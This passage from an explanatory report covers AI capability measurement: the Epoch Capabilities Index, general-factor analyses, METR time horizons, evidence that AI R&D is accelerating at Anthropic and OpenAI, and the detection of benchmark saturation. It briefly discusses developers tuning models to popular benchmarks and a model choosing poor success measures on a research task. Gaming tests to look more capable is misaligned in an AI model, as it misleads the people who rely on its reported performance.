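In practice, scores often shift only slightly between versions of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the 1 September data, and Epoch AI reported 162 on 16 September. But a one-point shift is larger than the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so evaluators should compare scores only from the same version of the index and record its date.

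#### Where the scores come from

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and adds older ones to cover weaker models. Some scores come from model developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its own test runs and independent leaderboards reduce this problem because they include poor results as well as good ones.

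Developers can also train a model to do well on popular benchmarks, which raises its index value more than its general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of models with public weights do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind closed models than their index values indicate.

### What the entry rule means for a ladder

Epoch AI adjusts scores to a common range and includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% and 100%. The rule makes sense because a score of 99% shows that a model's ability is far above a test's difficulty but hardly shows how far.

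A frontier model can therefore take dozens of easy tests and still not qualify for an ECI value. On a mathematics ladder that runs from HellaSwag to the Erdős conjectures, Claude Fable 5 has only two scores in the required range, 87% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. It scores close to the maximum on the lower rungs and solved none of the Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark run. It has an ECI value only because it also took tests of other skills, such as coding.

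Steep benchmarks soon stop helping the best models qualify. On ARC-AGI, a model's expected score rises from 10% to 90% over about 21 index points. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, they would cross this range in about a year and a half, and keeping four tests this steep in range would require adding one every four and a half months.

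Saturated rungs can also distort the fit, because the ECI formula rises to 100% even if errors in the test make that score impossible. Suppose wrong labels limit every model to 98% on a test where the formula predicts 99.9% for a strong model. The expected scatter shrinks near 100%, so if it is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, a score of 98% would be three standard deviations too low for this model. To account for the shortfall, the fit would have to lower the model's estimated capability, flatten the test's slope or assume more noise. Adjusting the scores for the ceiling before fitting avoids this.

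### How well one number fits

Anyone who puts all models on one scale assumes that the tests mostly measure the same thing. The data clearly contradict the opposite assumption, that the benchmarks measure unrelated abilities. *AI Cartography* (2026) attributes that assumption to many leaderboards.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks (15 according to its methods note) rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

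But these correlations partly reflect how much models have improved over time. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Rankings may differ much more between tests when all the models are from the same year.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. He took 19 models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval (a test of writing short programs) and calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. It captured 90%. He then used a straight-line trend to predict each score from the model's release date, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The first component still captured 77% of the remaining variation. When people take varied mental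 tests, it typically captures 40% to 60%.

A larger analysis gives a similar result without that correction. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared. On four of the benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. But the second figure comes from only four models, and with so few, the first component would often explain more than half the variance even if the scores were unrelated. The strongest of these models also scored close to the maximum on several of the tests, where differences are mostly noise. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

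### What the single number leaves out

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half of the variation in scores. That analysis includes a wider variety of tests than Krakauer's, including tests of operating a computer, understanding video and playing games. The choice of tests therefore greatly affects how general ability appears to be.

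The second component in Epoch AI's data is high for models that are good at acting over many steps with tools but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI. On this evidence alone, the component could be noise, because it was barely larger than one that random data would produce, and Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the data with estimates from similar models.

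But Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. On a software test, Claude models did better than expected from their capability, and on a test involving images they did worse, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that most generations of Claude had done better in software and worse in mathematics than expected from their general index scores, though the gap in mathematics had nearly disappeared for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

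#### Separate indices for mathematics and software

Epoch AI measures such differences with domain indices. *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, then estimates a model's capability again from its mathematics or software scores alone. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in a domain. A cybersecurity index required a separate fit with 34 additional benchmarks because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

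| September 2026 | General | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

A single number cannot show that Astra leads in mathematics while Fable 5.1 leads in software. The software lead is only three points, about the same as the plus-or-minus uncertainty for recent models on the general index, but it fits the long-standing pattern for Claude.

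The two columns are harder to compare with each other. Epoch AI uses the same two models as anchors, with the same values, in each domain, but the two models have very different strengths. On the second component, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the five most Claude-like models, and GPT-5 is the least Claude-like of all. GPT-5's lead was therefore probably larger in mathematics than in software, but it counts as 20 points on both indices, so a point may represent more improvement in mathematics than in software.

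For the same reason, Epoch AI warns against using domain indices to judge whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software over the years. The indices can still show that one family of models has moved ahead of others in a domain, or that a model has made an unusual jump.

#### The number of dimensions depends on the tests

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed 100 models' results on individual questions instead of their average scores, using more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. The safety dimension is unsurprising because ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety collection. Ai2 notes that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions.

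The method can help check whether a test measures what evaluators use it to measure. Evaluators usually count BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety test. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety, so a low score may mostly mean that a model misunderstood the questions. BenchMIRT was also right 79% of the time when predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for predictions from the model's average score on the benchmark. For ranking models, however, the plain average was slightly better.

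Earlier studies disagreed in the same way, with one finding three factors and another only one. *ADELE technical blog* attributes this partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling collections of tests that cover most human abilities before they drew conclusions from such analyses, and nobody has done the same for AI.

### Putting people on the scale

Adding human results makes the problem with a single number much more obvious. Most people score almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on the science questions of GPQA, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking of difficulty fits both groups. When researchers added human results to a one-dimensional version of the ECI, they had to drop eight benchmarks that people find easy.

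In 2026 they extended the index to four kinds of skill. Benchmarks draw on these skills in different proportions, and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The model includes nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of domain experts. After fitting the model, they named each skill based on the benchmarks that depend most purely on it.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
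|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and VPCT, a test of visual physics | Probably above the average person, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Probably above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, the ARC science questions | Unknown, because nobody has run the most typical tests on current models |

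The scientific result is less impressive than it looks, because the science tests reward remembering facts from a whole field. That is easier for a model trained on the field's literature than for a specialist, and it is weak evidence of the ability to do research. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 95%, domain experts 81%, and skilled generalists 22%, which is worse than guessing. On the test of hazardous chemistry, even people with a PhD in the field scored only 43%.

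#### Better predictions from very little data

The researchers tested how well the four-skill model and a one-dimensional index predicted scores that they had not used. Each earned more points for giving higher probability to the actual scores. The four-skill model was ahead by about 1,000 points, with an uncertainty of 33. But the comparison included human results and tests that people find easy, so part of the advantage must come from the difference between people and AI models. The result therefore doesn't show that evaluators need four numbers to compare AI models.

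The data are also sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four skills. At first, repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of skills. The researchers then assumed that experts are at least as good as less qualified people at every skill, and that each new model in a family is likely to be better than the last. With these assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four skills. A version with three skills still gave conflicting results.

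Even so, four of the ten runs placed the human levels and 18 small or older models differently from the other six. Both groups fit the scores equally well. In the six, the best models were about as good as a skilled generalist at agentic tasks. In the four, they were about to overtake every human level, but were still below the average person in fluid intelligence. Settling this disagreement would take more human results rather than more runs. The need is greatest on agentic tasks, where only a handful of human measurements exist.

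For models, it is therefore reasonable to use one number for trends and rough comparisons, and domain indices when a decision depends on a particular skill. Anyone who claims that AI has passed a human level should name the skill and the tests.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores are strongly correlated. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, there are many separate abilities, but companies work on them all at once because customers want them all.

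Krakauer recounts a similar dispute in psychology that began early in the twentieth century. Charles Spearman argued that scores on mental tests correlate because they all depend on a general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied that scores would also correlate if each test drew on a large sample of small abilities and the samples overlapped. Thomson's account could also apply to language models, since they learn from much the same text.

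If a general ability is responsible, a model with a high ECI should also do well at a job that resembles none of the 41 benchmarks. If companies instead improve each skill separately, a high ECI is only weak evidence that a model can do a job no company has trained its models to do. Progress would then also depend on continued spending, because every skill would need its own training data.

The history of AI offers examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI considers Claude's uneven profile weak evidence that abilities are separate, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence,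 though companies might buy such data even if it improved many other abilities too.

More benchmark scores of the usual kind won't settle the question, because they would rise together under both explanations. Krakauer's 77% figure, calculated after removing the effect of release dates, doesn't settle it either, because a company with more money than its rivals could build a better model in every domain by either route.

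Training experiments would be far more informative. A developer could take two copies of a model, train one on software tasks and give the other the same amount of extra general training, then test both on mathematics, science and vision. The first copy should gain in all these subjects if software training improves a general ability, but mainly in software if the abilities are separate. Kordi and colleagues' training experiments covered only small models and transfer within single benchmarks. The large companies could run this comparison on frontier models, and may already have the results.

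Outsiders could test models on something unusual that no company has trained for, and Epoch AI proposes checking whether the scores follow the general component. It says this would be difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, and because tests on which top models do badly get the most attention, which makes odd weaknesses look more common than they are. Evaluators could avoid this bias by choosing a set of unusual tasks in advance and publishing the results for all of them.

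Records of what companies spent on each skill, and when, would also help. If abilities are separate, scores in a domain should stay nearly flat until a company starts to invest in it. If they rise before then, along with scores in the domains where the company does invest, a general ability is the more likely explanation.

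## Reading the pace of progress

The simplest way to measure the pace of progress with a ladder of benchmarks is to record how long each test lasted before models nearly finished it. In the table, a test counts as nearly finished once the best score reaches about 90%.

| Rung | Introduced | Nearly finished | Time taken | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | By November 2024 (above 90%) | About 44 months | Saturated |
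| GSM8K | October 2021 | March 2023 (92%) | 17 months | Saturated |
| Mock AIME | Contests of 2024 and 2025 | August 2025 (91%) | Under 2 years | Little headroom |
| Olympiad proofs | New problems every year | July 2025 (five of six problems) | – | Renewed yearly |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | June 2026 (87%) | 19 months | Little headroom |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | June 2026 (88%) | 11 months | Saturated (98%) |
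| Open Problems | January 2026 | Not yet | – | Several problems solved |
| FrontierMath Erdős | August 2026 | Not yet | – | 3% in the first benchmark run |

A benchmark lasts longer when models improve slowly, but also when it starts further beyond the best models' ability or its scores rise more gradually as models improve. So although MATH lasted four times as long as Tier 4, models are not necessarily improving four times as fast now.

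Suppose the best models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a new test has a slope of 0.2. If they score 2% on it at first, they need about 30 more ECI points to reach 90%, which takes 26 months. If they start at 20%, they need only 18 points, which takes 15 months. With a slope of 0.1 and a start at 2%, reaching 90% would take more than four years. The models improve at the same speed in all three cases.

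Starting scores don't explain why the later benchmarks in this ladder lasted less time, since the first models scored at most 7% on MATH, under 2% on FrontierMath and about 5% on Tier 4. But MATH mixes five levels of difficulty, which probably made its scores rise more slowly. Epoch AI also corrected Tier 4's answer key just before the score reached 88%, so part of the final jump came from the correction. The table is therefore good evidence that models now master hard tests within two years, but only weak evidence that models are improving faster than before.

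### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR orders all its tasks on one scale, the time people take to complete them, which avoids switching between tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works in practice.

1. Collect tasks that a program can score. METR has used about 230, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

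2. Time people on them. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average out at two. If it has no usable times, it relies on an estimate.

3. Run the model on each task several times and record every attempt as a success or a failure.

4. Fit a response curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length.

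5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. With the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes.

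A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

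### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that the horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. The horizon grows to 3.3 times its length in a year at the slower rate and eight times at the faster one.

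The tasks then began to get too easy for the models. METR added more in January 2026 but acknowledged that it still had relatively few that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by making the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered some of those horizons by up to 20%. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

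By June, METR could no longer find the upper limit of the strongest models' abilities. Claude Mythos 5, for example, did too well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks for the results to show its limit (METR, 2026).

METR published results on new, harder tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which means they grow about tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

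Adding harder tasks to the top of this ladder is expensive. If 50 tasks each take 32 hours, timing two specialists on every task would take 3,200 hours and cost $960,000 at $300 an hour.

#### Why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours, was so wide because METR had too few long tasks. None was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval was more than twice the length of the longest task. Beyond 30 hours, METR could only extrapolate from the assumed shape of the curve.

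A March post by METR (2026) shows how easily the estimate moved:

- Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well.
- When METR changed all the failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell to nine hours, although the altered results were better. The original curve had to be shallow to fit a few failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve stays above 50% for longer.
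- Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are probably too high on average, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

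The trend is much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every task took twice as long as METR thought, all the horizons would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

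An error that grows with task length would change the estimated pace of progress. For example, if METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, it would underestimate the length of those tasks relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Objections to the time horizon

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people share the chart widely, often suggesting that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading and agrees with several common criticisms of the chart.

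**The tasks come from a narrow field.** METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different horizon lengths. According to a January note by METR (2026), horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Any report of a horizon should therefore name the field.

The professionals METR timed had not seen the projects before. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project might finish much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't correspond to a day's work for a regular employee.

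**Many jobs need a success rate of 99%, not 50%.** METR replies that measuring a 99% time horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. It expects a similar trend at 99% because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That inference is reasonable for the rate of growth, but the length of the 99% horizon remains unknown.

**Equal multiples of time may not be equally hard.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for models hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

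Fithian's result weakens the evidence for an acceleration before 2025, when the best models were still progressing through that easy range. It doesn't explain the fast growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed 30 minutes, and beyond that point difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of time.

### Detecting an acceleration

A flexible curve always fits old data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit alone doesn't show that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later data. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its error over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

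They applied this to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. On the first three, a single straight line did clearly worse than two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't determine the exact rate.

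A single straight line fitted WeirdML best. This may be because developers have not trained much for its setting, which allows only five submissions and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

#### One speed-up or two

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Anthropic redacted most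 of the evidence METR found most informative.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. In the ECI data, the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Each company's progress sped up once, and Anthropic's change could be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, a year later than at OpenAI.

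The shape of the change is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The policy also requires that AI's contribution plausibly explains the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic would not have crossed it on dprkay's reading of the chart, unless the jump counts towards the rate.

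#### The loss and the benchmarks disagree

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a much sharper break than any benchmark. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, and the lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year afterwards. The fall became four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

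| Measure | Change in 2024 | Change since late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best models overall | About twice as fast | No break to match the loss |
| ECI, Anthropic's models | None | About twice as fast |
| Time horizon | Faster | Little further change |
| WeirdML | None | None by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | None | Four to ten times as fast |

The loss hardly moved when the benchmarks sped up in 2024, and the overall ECI showed no matching change in trend when the loss began to fall quickly. Techkoll reports a tentative explanation that METR published on 5 December: OpenAI could have first improved mainly how well its models use long outputs to work through problems, and improved its base models later. Models that are better at this score higher on benchmarks, but a base model's loss doesn't measure the skill.

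Even the break in the loss may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its president described the model of about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. If so, the steep fall partly reflects delayed gains, and it should slow once OpenAI has caught up. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and it had not stalled beforehand.

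The three measures that sped up in 2024 all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. They are therefore not independent confirmations of the speedup.

### Do the steps have equal size?

So far, this section has treated a one-point gain on the ECI, or a doubling of the time horizon, as the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property.

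The Celsius scale has equal steps. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, so we can say that a room is warming faster than before. A measure without equal steps gives only an order. It can show that one model is better than another, but not whether the latest improvement was larger than the previous one.

Suppose that three models appear a year apart, with horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours and a slope of 1.

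| Year | Horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | – | – | 50% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 16 hours | 12 | 2 | 94% |

The three columns describe the same models, but their progress speeds up when measured in hours, stays steady when measured in doublings, and slows down when measured by success on one-hour tasks.

The ECI and the time horizon differ in this way. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that five ECI points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is the same as a doubling about every four months. On a chart, the ECI gain looks like a straight line, while the repeated doubling looks like a curve that keeps getting steeper.

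Lewis goes through the measures one by one:

- **Benchmark scores.** Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.
- **The ECI.** Its steps depend on the assumed shape of the response curve. Moving from 27% to 50% counts as half as much as moving from 50% to 88% only because the formula makes it so.
- **Pretraining loss.** It has a natural unit, but so does human reaction time, and someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent.
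- **Time horizons.** Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything in AI up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis also suspects that the 2024 acceleration comes partly from the tests. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while the longer ones need many steps in a row. Small gains on each step compound into a large gain on a long task, so steady progress could appear to speed up when models move on to the longer tasks. The ECI's mix of benchmarks also changed around 2024, when many new ones for mathematics, coding and reasoning arrived. On average, the slopes of these newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones.

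#### What can be said in reply

Epoch AI calls the ECI linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and says that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Lewis's point about the formula is a good objection to the first claim. The second is easier to defend, because a sudden break in a trend doesn't depend on ten-point gains being equal.

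If the pace of progress suddenly doubles on one scale, it also doubles on any scale that smoothly stretches or compresses the first, because the stretching multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same number. A gradual acceleration can disappear on another scale, and so can a difference in pace between distant periods.

This reply fails if the scale has a seam at that point, as Lewis suspects. But a seam would bend each company's trend when its models reached a certain level, whatever the date. If Anthropic's models had already passed the level at which OpenAI's trend bent, and kept their old pace until late 2025, a seam can't explain both companies' changes. Plotting each company's progress against the level of its models, as well as against the date, would test this.

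Another reply is to drop the word "capability" and keep the units that people care about. Hours of human work are a real unit, so a doubling of the horizon is a fact about task length, even if we can't infer anything exact about intelligence from it. This claim is narrower, because it covers only the kind of tasks that METR timed. Lewis partly accepts this reply and thinks economic measures, such as what people pay for a better model, are the least bad.

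| Claim | Does it need equal steps? |
|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B at these tasks | No |
| A model has solved a problem that no earlier model could | No |
| Open models reach the level of the best closed models after a certain number of months | No |
| The trend broke on a certain date | No, unless the tests changed at the same level |
| Task length doubles every 3.6 months | No, but it applies only to these tasks |
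| This release was a bigger leap than the last one | Yes |
| AI capability is growing exponentially | Yes |
| AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software | Yes |

The claim about open models still holds because it compares dates, and time is measured in equal units. Evaluators can often replace a doubtful statement about the size of a gap with a comparison of dates. For example, they can say that a model matches the best model from nine months earlier instead of saying that it is five points behind.

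### From benchmark gains to real work

Even a perfect scale for benchmark performance might not reflect progress in ordinary work, partly because developers can tune their models to popular tests. METR checked for this by leaving out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, and most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

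That check would catch leaked tasks, but it wouldn't catch developers training on anything that resembles a benchmark. Tasks that can be scored automatically are suitable for both benchmarks and training, so models may improve faster on benchmarks than on work that can't be scored automatically. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML is weak evidence for this, because its tasks can be scored automatically but its unusual limits make it unlike typical training.

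Messier tasks give stronger evidence of progress. METR found that models did worse on tasks with less tidy instructions and goals, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it. In June, Mythos 5 solved tasks that no public model had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

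METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The record of progress on such tasks is still short, but Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

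Productivity experiments would be more direct, but METR (2026) explains that accurately comparing researchers' work with and without AI is very difficult. Lewis points out that the existing results follow the benchmarks only loosely. While the time horizon rose from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software developers went from a slowdown of roughly 20% to a speedup of roughly 20%, with many caveats.

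#### What companies measure inside

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that the company's agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

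A success rate of 46% puts the agents' horizon on this work at slightly under three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured for public models. The gap looks larger at 80% reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from ECI scores with companies' internal figures and finds the projections 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The projection may account for part of this gap, since METR had not measured those horizons directly.

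The pace is harder to judge from the internal figures. If the slope is 1, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means the horizon grew 2.9-fold, doubling about every four and a half months. That is not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. Naam, however, finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Neither calculation allows for changes in what staff ask the agents to do. If staff assign harder work as the models improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

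## Correcting, replacing and retiring tests

Comparing models over time only works if each test still distinguishes between them, its answer key is correct, and a given score means the same this year as last. Without maintenance, these conditions soon fail. Maintainers have to notice when a test stops working, find out why, and correct, replace or retire it without making earlier scores useless.

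### Detecting saturation

Akhtar and colleagues define a saturation index that anyone can calculate from a public leaderboard. It compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that luck could produce. With scores written as fractions (*s*₁ for the best model and *s*₅ for the fifth) and *n* questions in the test, the formulas are:

standard error of the gap = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*)

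index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

An index near 1 means the top models have similar scores, and an index near 0 means their scores are well apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best scored 98.2%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so the standard error is √((0.0079 + 0.0177) / 22.4), or 0.034. The gap of 0.010 between the two scores is 0.30 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.92.

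Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The index uses the best score so far as its ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. For example, LiveBench, a test with regularly renewed questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best score was only about 79%.

The formula also divides by the square root of *n* instead of *n*, which makes small tests look saturated. On a 41-task test such as FrontierMath's Tier 4, five models scoring around 50% would have to be spread over 17 percentage points to get an index below 0.7.

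A maintainer can check the result by using the full number of questions and allowing for the fact that even equally good models don't get identical scores. Among five equally good models, the gap between first and fifth averages 2.3 standard errors of a single score, and it exceeds 3.9 only about 5% of the time. (This assumes that the models' luck is unrelated. On shared questions the gap is usually smaller.)

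| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Index | Gap in standard errors of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 5.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 12.3 |

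Both methods show that LiveBench and MATH-500 no longer separated the top five models. They give different results for LiveCodeBench, where the index is high but the gap is slightly larger than chance would normally produce. Humanity's Last Exam still separated the models clearly, but the leaderboards appear to predate the models of mid-2026, so the exam may separate today's best models less well.

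#### What predicts saturation

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant. For a maintainer, the more useful finding is that so many young benchmarks were already saturated. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation includes test size.

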